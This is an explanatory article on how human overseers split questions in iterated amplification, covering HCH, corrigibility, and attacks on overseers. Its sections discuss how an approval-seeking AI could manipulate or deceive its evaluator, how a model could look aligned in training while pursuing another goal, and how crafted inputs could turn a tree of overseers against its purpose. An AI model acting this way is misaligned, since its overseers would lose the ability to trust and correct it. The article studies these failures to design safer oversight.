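# Instructions for Human Overseers in Iterated Amplification

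## What the overseer does and why the instructions matter

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to do work that no single person could do or check. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea during the 2010s and was at OpenAI when he published the first experiments. A human overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the AI system, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The system then learns to produce that answer without the intermediate steps. This gives the overseer a better assistant for harder questions, and the process repeats.

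*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the problem that iterated amplification addresses, which is a shortage of training signals. A learning system needs a measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph correctly. But for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, nobody can reliably judge whether a proposed decision is good, and waiting years for the outcome gives the system too little to learn from. The usual solution is to train on a substitute that is easy to measure, which creates a different risk. A system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

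### One round of training

Each round starts with amplification. Christiano and colleagues call the human H and the current model X. H receives a question Q, asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer A. The researchers keep the whole transcript.

In the distillation step that follows, X trains by ordinary supervised learning to predict A from Q alone, without the intermediate subquestions. To save human time, a second model, H′, learns from the transcripts which subquestion H would ask next and how H would combine the replies. H′ then takes H's place in generating the question-and-answer pairs used to train X.

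At the start, X answers at random, so its help is useless. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With an assistant that handles easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. The gain per round can be small, because X only needs to learn from something a little better than itself, but over many rounds the growth is large. Suppose each overseer can consult two assistants, the first assistants contribute nothing, and every copy is faithful. After one round the model imitates one person, after two rounds a team of three, and after n rounds a team of 2ⁿ − 1, or about a thousand people after ten rounds and about a million after twenty.

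The 2018 experiments tested this loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to say where a given item ended up after the same reshuffling of 64 items was applied up to 63 times. The rule for splitting the question was short: to find where 2k applications lead, ask where k lead, then where another k lead from there. The model learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the overseer per puzzle, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples.

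The overseer in these experiments, however, was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's account of the work, Christiano and Amodei also call it preliminary and expect later versions to include feedback from humans.

### HCH, and a question three levels deep

If the copying were perfect and computation unlimited, the overseer could consult a machine that answers exactly as the overseer would, given access to the same machine. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". It amounts to an enormous tree of people, each of whom answers one question with help from the people below them. HCH describes what the training aims at, but nobody can build it. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training arrives at HCH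 only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate such a tree with the example of a city that wants to know which of two designs for its public transit system is better.

- The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.
- The person who receives the cost question asks about construction, about maintenance, about disruption and other non-financial costs, and about how to weigh costs now against costs later.
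- The person who receives the construction question asks which past projects are comparable and what they cost, and how the present project differs from them.

The people at the third level can answer from records, and they pass their answers back up. Suppose, with invented figures, that design A is estimated to cost 2.0 billion and design B 1.4 billion, based on comparable projects, but B also needs a river crossing that those projects didn't have, which adds 0.3 billion. The person responsible for construction reports that A costs 0.3 billion more to build. The person one level up also learns that A saves 20 million a year in maintenance. Over thirty years, that saving is worth about 450 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, which makes A cheaper overall, but only about 225 million at 8 per cent, which makes B cheaper. The person at the top sees only the conclusion about cost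 and considers it alongside the conclusions about usefulness and risk.

The discount rate depends partly on interest rates, which someone can look up, and partly on how much the city cares about its future residents, so the construction records can't determine it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers requires such value judgements, and they hope the model will learn the values along with the skill.

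### Copying answers or earning approval

Distillation comes in two main forms. Hubinger defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate the answers a human would give with access to that model. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes answers, the overseer rates them with the help of assistants, and the model learns to give answers that earn high ratings. The 2018 experiments used imitation, although Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use a learned reward instead.

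The instructions need to explain how to produce answers if the model imitates the overseer, and how to recognise good answers, including ones no person would have thought of, if the overseer rates them. Human judges need similar guidance in debate, a related method in which AI systems argue before them.

Approval also carries a risk that imitation largely avoids. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, discusses Abram Demski's analysis that an agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to get a high score. The proposed remedy is to have the overseer evaluate the plan before the agent acts on it. A plan to brainwash the overseer then scores badly, because the overseer has not yet been brainwashed. This remedy is incomplete when the output is text, because the overseer must read an answer to rate it, and a manipulative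 answer affects the overseer as they read it.

Byrnes lists two further difficulties. No human can inspect the billions of plans that such an agent would consider, so a learned substitute must do it, and its judgments may differ from the person's. An evaluator also cannot judge a plan for a new technology if they do not understand its terms. Christiano's answer to the second difficulty is amplification, which gives the overseer assistants to explain and check the plan. Byrnes does not accept this answer. He thinks approval-directed agents may be worth rescuing, but that the amplification algorithms would never become powerful enough to matter. If he is right about the algorithms, good instructions would do little more than make a weak system safer.

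### What "aligned" and "corrigible" mean here

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He called this "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system may misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or fail to see that a side effect is bad. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

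That last case shows that the definition leaves a lot uncovered. A tree of well-meaning people can still cause a disaster by mistake, so the instructions have to supply some of the knowledge that good intentions don't provide. Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, both about what "trying" means for a machine and about what "what H wants" means for a person.

Corrigibility is the more practical idea. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word for a system that helps its users to

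- find out whether they built the right AI, and correct their mistakes
- stay informed about its behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises
- make better decisions and clarify their preferences
- acquire resources and remain in effective control of them
- make sure that their AI systems go on doing all this.

Christiano argues that corrigibility tolerates error in a way that a fixed set of values does not. A system with a slightly distorted copy of its users' values would ordinarily pass the distortion on to any successor it built. A corrigible system would try to correct the distortion, because its users would want that. Christiano pictures a broad basin in which systems drift towards the bottom wherever they start. In amplification, he argues, values may shift slightly each time the overseer and assistants form a larger system, but the larger system will keep trying to correct any shift too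 small to break corrigibility.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, doubts that anyone should rely on learned corrigibility. In Christiano's account of the objection, a system that seems corrigible while it is less capable than people might behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle, so the principle should be simple enough for researchers to formalise and check. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the system reasons rather than being something the system considers and might reject. This is because people would have supervised the individual steps of its reasoning. He concedes that learned corrigibility does not offer adequate protection when the learning fails. His argument is informal, and much of it depends on what the supervised steps look like, which the instructions determine.

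### How a habit spreads

Imitative amplification has no reward function to define a good answer. Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in how the human coordinates the copies of the model. This is easy to see in their experiments, where a hand-written program contained all the instructions. The program for finding the distance between two points in a network worked roughly like this. If a single link joined the start to the destination, it answered 1. If not, it asked a copy of the model for the first stop on the route, then checked that a link to that stop existed. If the link didn't exist, it answered "?". Otherwise it asked another copy for the distance from that stop to the destination and added one. Checking the copy's answer and returning "?" are policies for handling distrust and admitting failure, and the model could learn them only from the program.

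Overseers bring habits too, and the method repeats them across many people and training rounds. Suppose the instructions for the transit question tell every overseer to report a single best estimate. The person who looked up past projects found costs for design B between 1.2 and 1.9 billion, but reports only 1.4 billion. The overseers higher in the tree never learn about that range, and each drops a range of their own, so the person at the top receives a confident comparison that the evidence does not support. The model then trains on that answer and becomes the assistant in the next round, where overseers consult a system that already leaves out uncertainty.

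In an organisation of a thousand people, one person may catch a mistake that another missed, because people differ, but overseers who follow the same instructions will tend to make the same mistake. Ordinary errors also accumulate. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each added level because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers below it. The method is economically attractive because it needs few overseer decisions, but this also means that a few thousand examples of one person's practice may determine how the system handles everything else.

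### Two separate safety questions

The case for the method's safety requires showing that HCH itself would be safe if somebody could run it, and that a trained model would approximate HCH without introducing dangers of its own. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

Hubinger draws the same distinction in terms of outer and inner alignment. A training objective is outer aligned if a model that really pursued it would be acceptable. For imitative amplification, this means HCH must be aligned, which he expects to depend heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that actually pursues the objective. A model could instead learn to look right during training while pursuing something else. Even an honest model may not reason as the overseers did. Christiano and colleagues point out that training discards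 the tree, and that the model may reach the same answers in a completely different way. Flawless instructions would therefore not guarantee a safe model.

Instructions affect the safety of HCH, but they also have to make the tree competent, whether they are a short briefing or a long overseer's manual. Hubinger observes that if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, imitative amplification will perform worse than other systems. He adds that only the people who supply the training data need to be able to split up such problems, not an arbitrary untrained person.

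The instructions must also make the tree safe, so that many small, sensible steps still add up to an attempt to help the user and leave the user in control. They must also protect overseers from misleading inputs. A persuasive but false argument, or a threat, might turn one overseer against the purpose of the whole tree, and that overseer's answers go to others. Hubinger wants the people in the tree to drive its conclusions, not ideas that prevail because they are good at spreading. Such caution reduces competence, since an overseer who refuses to read a doubtful document also misses whatever is true in it.

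## How much the overseer sees and how much is written down

Before choosing particular rules, anyone who writes instructions for overseers has to decide how much of the overseer's behaviour to specify in advance and how much text each overseer may read. These choices constrain each other, because a team can write out a response to every possible input only if there are few possible inputs.

### A hired worker, a manual or a table

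AI safety researcher William Saunders describes three models of what could occupy each position, or node, in HCH, the idealised tree of overseers.

He calls the simplest one Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. A hired worker, Bob, receives a question of reasonable length in ordinary language. Bob thinks for a short time, asks other workers subquestions if needed, and returns an answer. The argument for this tree's safety is that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts, and has to put his requests to other workers in plain language that somebody could monitor. The tree's reasoning should therefore stay close to reasoning that people already use, which makes misinterpreting their values less likely.

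In the overseer's manual model, an AI safety team led by Alice writes guidance on how to split questions corrigibly. Bob studies the manual and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows what strategies and answers to expect from him. Saunders compares this to translation, where a person can learn to translate any sentence they meet even though nobody could write down the German for every ten-word English sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of that length, even if most are nonsense. Bob likewise can produce responses that would be too numerous to list.

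In the lookup table model, Alice's team chooses 100 million queries that it claims capture all human reasoning. For each query, it writes the subquestions to ask and some simple code to combine the answers. No person takes part once the tree is running. At one minute per entry, the table would take about 1.67 million hours to write, or about 830 working years of 2,000 hours. A thousand people could finish it in ten months. But a minute is very little time to write subquestions and working code. At ten minutes per entry, the same thousand people would need more than eight years.

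In the Mechanical Turk model, the safety argument depends on Bob's character. With a manual or a table, it depends on how Alice's team prepared, including the team's knowledge of AI safety, any properties it can prove, and demonstrations of the system at work.

Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk model doesn't fully explain why HCH might be safe. He accepts that a tree of well-meaning workers may be safer than a computation without people, but he would find it hard to trust such a tree to keep growing without handing control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computational process. Bob can mean well and still not know what to look out for. In the transit example, he might not know to pass on the range of past construction costs along with his best estimate, but a manual could include that instruction. Saunders leaves open how much of this design work a safe tree would need.

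Writing more down also has a drawback. Daniel Dewey, who compared Christiano's approach with more formal research on AI reasoning, thought that if a system learned to reason in ways people endorse, researchers would not have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before building it. With a lookup table, they would have to do so again, and Saunders agrees that this is true to some extent. A person with a manual can notice a typo in a question and still answer correctly, but a table fails unless it has an entry for the misspelt version. A team could generate such entries automatically and add a thousand sanity-check questions to flag trouble, but it would still need some process for correcting every way the reasoning could go wrong.

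### How corruption spreads through a tree

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calls a person a "high-bandwidth overseer" if they accept any request in natural language and have between fifteen minutes and a day to handle it. They may read as much as time allows, including the assistants' answers. The people in the transit example work this way. Saunders's main question about the competence of such overseers is whether they can break tasks into pieces of a reasonable size. For instance, could someone solve a problem from a maths textbook in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the subject and have only fifteen minutes each with the book?

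Such overseers are also exposed to whatever the text contains, including attacks. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. Saunders notes that an attack, such as blackmail or a misleading argument, may arrive with the original question, or an overseer may find it by chance and pass it on.

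Chance failures are the easier part to calculate. Suppose that each overseer goes wrong independently with probability p. All N overseers in a tree behave well with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. With p = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives these results:

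| Overseers in the tree | Probability that at least one goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

With two assistants per overseer, as in the earlier example of repeated training, the tree passes ten million nodes in the twenty-fourth round. A failure rate that hardly matters in an early experiment would make at least one failure almost certain a few rounds later.

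Independent failures have a fairly simple remedy, which is to have three copies answer each question and take the majority answer. A bad majority requires at least two copies to fail. If each copy fails with probability p of one in a million, the chance of that is about 3p², or three in a trillion. Across ten million such groups, the chance of any bad majority is about 0.003 per cent. Christiano calls the general problem "reliability amplification" and thinks it is probably solvable.

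A vote does not help against an attack, because the failures are no longer independent. If a clever argument for sabotage convinces one copy of Christiano, it will convince ten copies who read it. The attack's success then depends on whether the argument appears anywhere in the tree and whether the overseers who read it pass it on. A tree of a million copies built by doubling has only twenty levels, so an argument that starts at the bottom must persuade about twenty people in succession to reach the top. Any overseer who recognises it can stop it. Saunders takes Christiano to believe that high-bandwidth overseers are vulnerable enough that, after some number of rounds, the amplified system would probably become misaligned.

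### Keeping the inputs small

Christiano proposes splitting questions until no overseer has to read anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Saunders calls such a person a low-bandwidth overseer. They process only inputs from a finite set, including both the original question and the answers from assistants.

The overseer can still work with longer material by passing it on unread. In Christiano's procedure, called meta-execution, an overseer might see the message "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] points to a list that other copies hold. Suppose that reading the phrase "not playing solitaire" makes every overseer fail. If a different copy reads each word, no copy reads the whole phrase. A persuasive argument is harder to make safe this way, because somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano hopes that overseers could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises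 [a] and [b] without any one of them reading the whole argument, but he acknowledges that they may have to evaluate it directly.

*Universality and security amplification* gives the general argument in terms of complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and let k⁰ be the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, those questions are all safe. A group can break a question of complexity kᴬ or higher into pieces below kᴬ, so defeating the group takes a more complex attack than defeating one member. Building groups out of groups would keep raising the threshold until no attack of feasible complexity remained.

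This needs a measure of complexity under which the pieces are simpler than the whole. Christiano imagines a person who picks queries at random, using a mixture of strategies. If µ(Q) is the probability that this person picks query Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a query with probability 10⁻⁸ has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one with probability 10⁻³⁰ has a complexity of about 100 bits.

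Half of the time, the person picks a query and then picks one of the N subqueries that would arise in answering it. Subqueries that help to answer many queries therefore turn up often. For example, "When did this happen?" helps to answer both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A subquery's probability is at least the combined probability of all the queries that lead to it, divided by 2N. It is therefore more probable, and so simpler, than the original query if the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that combined probability. When N is 16, this fraction is 1/32, so the subquery must leave out about five bits of information about the original. An instruction writer can read this as a rule that a good subquestion should not reveal which larger question it came from. The argument is still a sketch, because Christiano says that his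 definition of complexity cannot be the right one and expects researchers to find something better.

### How small is small enough

Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries drawn at random from the mixture above not to contain an attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between attacks would appear. Saunders restates the figures as sizes of the set of permitted inputs. The two readings are close, because at most 10⁸ queries can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. But a random search that finds no attack doesn't show that the whole set is safe, because 10⁸ random draws from a set of 10⁸ equally likely inputs will miss about 37 per cent of them.

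Saunders converts the two figures into familiar kinds of input:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possibilities (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades each | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The last row seems to allow too many words. It implies about 2.6 bits per word, but a common estimate for English is about one bit per letter, which would allow only roughly 5 and 18 words. On either estimate, an overseer at the safe end could read one short sentence at most. A 500-word page has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities if the words can appear in any order.

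Christiano also estimates how long a search for attacks would take. One person who produces a query every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, gets through about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would need fifty years to reach 10⁸. Christiano expects a faster search, because the process can generate many queries at a time and people need to test only the candidate attacks. He also suspects that a little deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. With a hundredfold gain, ten people could do the equivalent of 10⁸ queries in six months. For 10³⁰ queries, one person would need about 5 × 10²¹ years even with a thousandfold gain.

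His guess that 10⁸ is safe assumes a well-prepared overseer: a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has heard about every issue his team can think of. He would be surprised if the search turned up an attack on such a person, and he thinks researchers could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. He bases this on intuition, not experiments, and it does not apply to a hired worker who has had no briefing.

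How much overseers see also affects how much researchers can write down. Saunders points out that once the set of inputs is finite, researchers could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. Any reason to doubt that a table could accomplish a task, however often the tree consults it, is therefore a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. A table for 10⁸ inputs would take 830 working years to write. For 10³⁰ inputs, the world's population would need about 10¹⁵ years at one minute per entry. Well before the number of inputs got that large, a team would have to rely on a manual and on its predictions of how people will apply it.

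### Safe overseers in an unsafe tree

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He awarded $3,000 to a commenter, eric_langlois, for an objection to the idea that limiting inputs protects the system. The objection was that overseers who pass each other unread material can together act as a general-purpose computer, with pointers serving as its memory. An attacker might then supply an input that amounts to a program, and the tree would run it even though no overseer had read anything harmful.

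The commenter adds that computing systems very easily become general-purpose computers by accident. Attackers already exploit this in ordinary software through return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of a program's existing code to make it do something its programmers never intended. A designer could try to prevent the tree from acting as a general-purpose computer, but a tree that can usefully answer general questions will probably have this ability anyway. Saunders adds that if a team accepts the risk and hopes that malicious inputs are hard to find, small inputs may make matters worse, because no overseer sees enough to detect the attack.

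The objection undercuts the step from "every overseer is safe" to "the tree is safe", which the complexity argument needs. It does not show that somebody could find such an input for a particular tree. In a note added to his 2016 account of security amplification, Christiano writes that meta-execution alone cannot work, although he still finds the basic approach plausible.

### Knowledge that people can't take apart

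When overseers see only small inputs, the system also loses some of what they know. Wei Dai, who won the largest share of Christiano's prize, gives the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence well without being able to state the knowledge they use, and they can apply that knowledge only by reading the whole sentence. If each overseer reads only two or three words, nobody in the tree can apply it, even if every overseer speaks fluent French.

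Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to keep splitting tasks. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and suggest consulting a dictionary. He describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thinks this could be acceptable if large groups of such overseers can still become arbitrarily capable, and if they learn a good policy for using outside sources, including human experts. But an attack can also fool a human translator who reads whole sentences, so each consultation is risky. Christiano says his proposal does not eliminate this problem but may separate it from the problem of training the system.

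Dai pressed the point in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, arguing that a competitor could use iterated amplification with larger pieces and get better translations. It seemed to him that the method could be aligned or reach state-of-the-art performance, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match a particular set of AI techniques, and that learning from a useful but potentially dangerous source, such as human experts, is a separate problem that occurs with or without AI. He conceded that his definition of alignment would include that problem and that he should state his claim more carefully. His answer narrows what he promises about the algorithm, but it gives little help to a team that needs a good translator and has to decide how many words its overseers may read.

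Image recognition raises the same difficulty, since people recognise a cat without listing its features. As evidence that overseers could manage with small inputs, Christiano described a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, in a passage that Saunders quotes. Two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims become simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Amplification could follow the same tree in reverse, with some overseers reading pixels, others combining their reports into lines, and others identifying ears and finally a cat. A pixel with 16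 possible shades carries four bits, well within a 27-bit limit.

Dai replied that this works only if the judge can explicitly understand the difference between the categories. He suggested replacing cats and dogs with photographs of two people who look alike. Viewers can reliably tell the faces apart by subtle differences in features or geometry, but can't explain them from memory. Even if the debaters accurately described every line in the photograph, the judge wouldn't know whose face it was. Three informal rounds of the game can't show what proportion of useful tasks are like recognizing the faces rather than the cat.

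Researchers have since built automated versions of this kind of game. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a weak judge classifies an image from only 4 of its 36 cells, while much stronger agents choose which cells to reveal. The experiment compares debate with consultancy, in which a single agent makes its case, and gives every protocol the same selection budget. It tests how well a judge can perform with a little well-chosen evidence. It doesn't address Dai's objection, because the judge learns to interpret the cells through training, and no person has to put that knowledge into words.

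Explicit reasoning can also be better than intuition. One respondent to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* observed that people who break down a maths problem seem to do no worse than those who solve it intuitively. The respondent wanted to know whether groups reasoning explicitly, with very large budgets, can outperform individuals using intuition. If they can, small pieces may be safer and easier to predict and analyse, but if they can't, the whole method has a serious problem. The respondent also came to expect that the individual tasks would be "absolutely tiny" and need an enormous amount of structure around them, perhaps more than people could follow.

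### Choosing a kind of overseer

A team could implement some version of high-bandwidth oversight now. Saunders notes that it could leave many hard questions for people to answer as they arise. A competent person with a summary of the relevant facts may make a good enough decision without an explicit theory of decision-making. Before using low-bandwidth oversight, researchers would have to work out how to split tasks into tiny pieces that stay both safe and useful, and how very simple responders could together handle difficult philosophical questions. Dai adds that overseers who see only fragments may misread what the user is asking for.

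Saunders warns against assuming that one overseer can offer the advantages of both kinds. The hope that an AI system will learn to reason as people do applies to high-bandwidth overseers, while Christiano's case for security depends on low-bandwidth ones. After separating the two, Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work. Christiano gave him $2,000 of the prize for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic, which suggests that Christiano thought the account was fair.

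Hubinger thinks amplification generally needs high-bandwidth overseers and doubts that low-bandwidth ones can do very much. He doesn't demonstrate this, but the translation and face examples also suggest it. If he is right, instruction writers can't rely on checking every input in advance, and the manual has to prepare overseers for text that nobody on the team has seen.

Saunders still sees uses for high-bandwidth overseers. Researchers might find another way to secure the system, for example by training the final model to behave well in the worst case even if its overseers are vulnerable. Experiments with large inputs could also reveal early failures, since people who can't split a task into large pieces won't be able to split it into small ones either. A team might also use high-bandwidth oversight as a stopgap on limited tasks, perhaps while designing a low-bandwidth replacement. The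 team would need to know how large the tree could grow before it failed. The one-in-a-million failure rate used above is only an illustration. At one in a thousand, a tree of a thousand overseers would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one who had failed.

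## Instructions for splitting a question into parts

Overseers need more guidance on dividing questions than "break it into easier parts", whether they read freely or read only fragments. An overseer could follow that advice and still write subquestions that nobody else understands, or keep dividing a question they could already have answered.

### What the instructions have to settle

At each step, an overseer either answers the question or requests a subtask first. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, write this choice as a short program. The program takes a task and any replies to earlier subtasks. If the replies are enough, it answers. Otherwise it requests one subtask, adds the reply to the others and checks again. Because it requests one subtask at a time, each request can depend on earlier replies.

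The program doesn't define "enough" or a good request. Instructions for people have to fill those gaps, and for the transit question they might include these rules:

- Answer without help if a single record contains the figure. Otherwise, split the question.
- Write each subquestion for somebody who has seen nothing else. "What did it cost?" fails this test, while "What did the city's last tram line cost to build, in 2020 prices?" passes.
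- Pass on any fact that could change the answer, such as the river crossing in design B.
- Convert all costs to the same year's prices before adding them, and report a range if the estimates differ.
- If you can't find a figure, report which records you searched. Don't guess.

A clumsy split can still be useful, since each round of training needs only a small gain. Christiano and colleagues add that the copies of the model can work one after another, so the method may suit tasks that a human team would struggle to divide.

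The choice of subquestions also affects the model's training, which must include the subquestions that overseers will ask as well as the questions that users care about. If a revised manual tells overseers to ask how reliable each record is, the model needs practice at judging reliability. Christiano and colleagues make the system's designer responsible for choosing the right mixture of training questions. In their experiments, they could choose a suitable mixture from the start because they knew every subquestion that their rules could produce.

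### An exact split

The reshuffling puzzle from the 2018 experiments is simple enough to follow all the way down. Write σ(x) for the position where an item that starts at position x ends up after one reshuffling, and σᵏ(x) for its position after k reshufflings. The overseer's rule has one form for even numbers and one for odd numbers:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ⁶⁴(x), the overseer asks for y = σ³²(x) and then for σ³²(y). Whoever receives a question about 32 reshufflings asks two questions about 16, and so on for six levels. The experiments stopped at 63 reshufflings, but 64 is a neater example because it halves evenly down to 1.

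Suppose that the positions run from 0 to 63 and that each reshuffling moves every item five places forward, with position 0 following position 63. An item that starts at position 3 then gives these questions along one branch of the tree:

| Question | First subquestion and reply | Second subquestion and reply |
|---|---|---|
| σ⁶⁴(3) | σ³²(3) = 35 | σ³²(35) = 3 |
| σ³²(3) | σ¹⁶(3) = 19 | σ¹⁶(19) = 35 |
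| σ¹⁶(3) | σ⁸(3) = 43 | σ⁸(43) = 19 |
| σ⁸(3) | σ⁴(3) = 23 | σ⁴(23) = 43 |
| σ⁴(3) | σ²(3) = 13 | σ²(13) = 23 |
| σ²(3) | σ(3) = 8 | σ(8) = 13 |

The item returns to position 3, as it should, because 64 moves of five places make exactly five trips around the 64 positions.

An overseer who worked through the whole tree would handle 127 questions, splitting 63 and answering the other 64 by simple lookup. Training avoids most of this work because the overseer makes only the top split once the model can answer questions about 32 reshufflings.

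This rule covers everything on the list above except failure. The overseer stops splitting at a single reshuffling, because the system looks up σ(x) and always returns the right answer. Each subquestion can be understood on its own. For example, "where do 32 reshufflings take item 35?" requires no background except the reshuffling itself, which every copy of the model can access. The overseer doesn't need judgement to combine the replies, because the reply to the last subquestion is also the answer to the original question.

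The overseer cannot notice a mistake. If the first assistant replies 36 when the answer is 35, the overseer asks where 32 more reshufflings take item 36, receives 4, and reports 4. A reshuffling never sends two items to the same place, so a mistake in the first reply makes the final answer wrong unless a second mistake cancels it. If the model answers questions about 32 reshufflings correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the overseer will answer questions about 64 correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

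Other rules in the same experiments had the overseer compare candidates. In the network puzzle, an overseer looking for the first stop on a route asks the model for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random. The overseer checks that a link to each candidate exists. If both links exist, the overseer asks for distances and keeps the closer candidate. A model trained on the result learns from an answer slightly better than its own first suggestion.

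When Christiano and colleagues decided whether the model was ready for larger puzzles, they ignored answers of "?", which the program used to indicate failure. They did so because a "?" is easy to predict and doesn't show that the model has mastered the task. A manual that rewards overseers for admitting failure has the same problem, because they could look careful by admitting failure too often.

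### Handling an object without reading it

The puzzles used short questions about a shared set of facts. Christiano's meta-execution handles larger or riskier objects through pointers, which the overseer sees only as labels such as [red]. A pointer can refer to another message or an agent. The overseer can view a message that a pointer refers to, create an agent, send an agent a message and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked the question.

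One of Christiano's examples asks for the smallest element of a list according to [blue], which holds the standard of comparison. The overseer sees that the list has a first element, [green], and that [purple] holds the rest. They could proceed as follows:

1. Ask an assistant whether [purple] is empty. If it is, reply with [green].
2. Otherwise, ask another assistant for the smallest element of [purple] according to [blue]. The reply is a new pointer, [red].
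3. Ask whether [green] is smaller than [red] according to [blue].
4. Reply with whichever pointer won the comparison.

The overseer never learns whether the list contains numbers, budgets or philosophical arguments. The assistant who receives [purple] follows the same steps, so a list of a thousand elements would need a chain of about a thousand overseers. If overseers were told to halve the list each time, ten levels would be enough. Both rules give the right answer, but a mistake or a slow reply does more damage in a long chain.

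Nobody in this system can change an existing message. If an overseer asks for a sorted version of [purple], they receive a new pointer, [black], and [purple] stays the same. Christiano chose this design because people who could change shared material would need to know how everyone else was using it, and the instructions would have to cover all those uses. An overseer who only replies to questions needs to know what makes a reply accurate and helpful.

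The procedure also limits effort with a budget. The first overseer might receive 10⁹ operations, and uses one each time they look at a message or send a request to an assistant. Overseers give part of their budget to the assistants they consult, who can return what they don't use. An overseer who runs out has to reply immediately, but they can use the reply to explain what happened and ask for more.

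At the end, a computer program has to turn the final message into something the system can act on. It asks for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the text, and repeats this until nothing remains. If necessary, it breaks each of these requests into yes-or-no questions, and it asks again if the reply is neither "yes" nor "no".

### The missing worked example

These rules cover how messages travel, but not what an overseer should ask about a difficult sentence or a policy proposal. Christiano sketched possible guidance for translation. One instruction would be to list the most plausible meanings of an expression, and the manual would explain a notation for writing down meanings and what makes an answer good.

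Wei Dai asked Christiano for a complete example that followed one task down a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom, with the exact input, output and list of subquestions at every step. He proposed a test task, which was to find the meaning of an ambiguous twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still.

In Christiano's reply, the overseer receives a pointer to the list of words and tries each way of cutting the list in two. For each cut, they ask for the plausible meanings of each part, then ask which meanings the parts could have together and how plausible each combination is. One cut separates "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" from the rest of the sentence. Christiano described the form the meanings would take but didn't write any out in full. He thought finding the other reading Dai had in mind would require going much deeper, perhaps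 by searching a large collection of texts.

The sketch leaves a lot for the instructions to specify. A twenty-word sentence has nineteen places to cut. If overseers repeated the procedure on every part down to single words and never reused an answer, they would ask about a phrase 3¹⁹ times, or roughly 1.2 billion. But the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words. A rule for storing and reusing answers would remove nearly all the repetition, though overseers would still have to combine the meanings.

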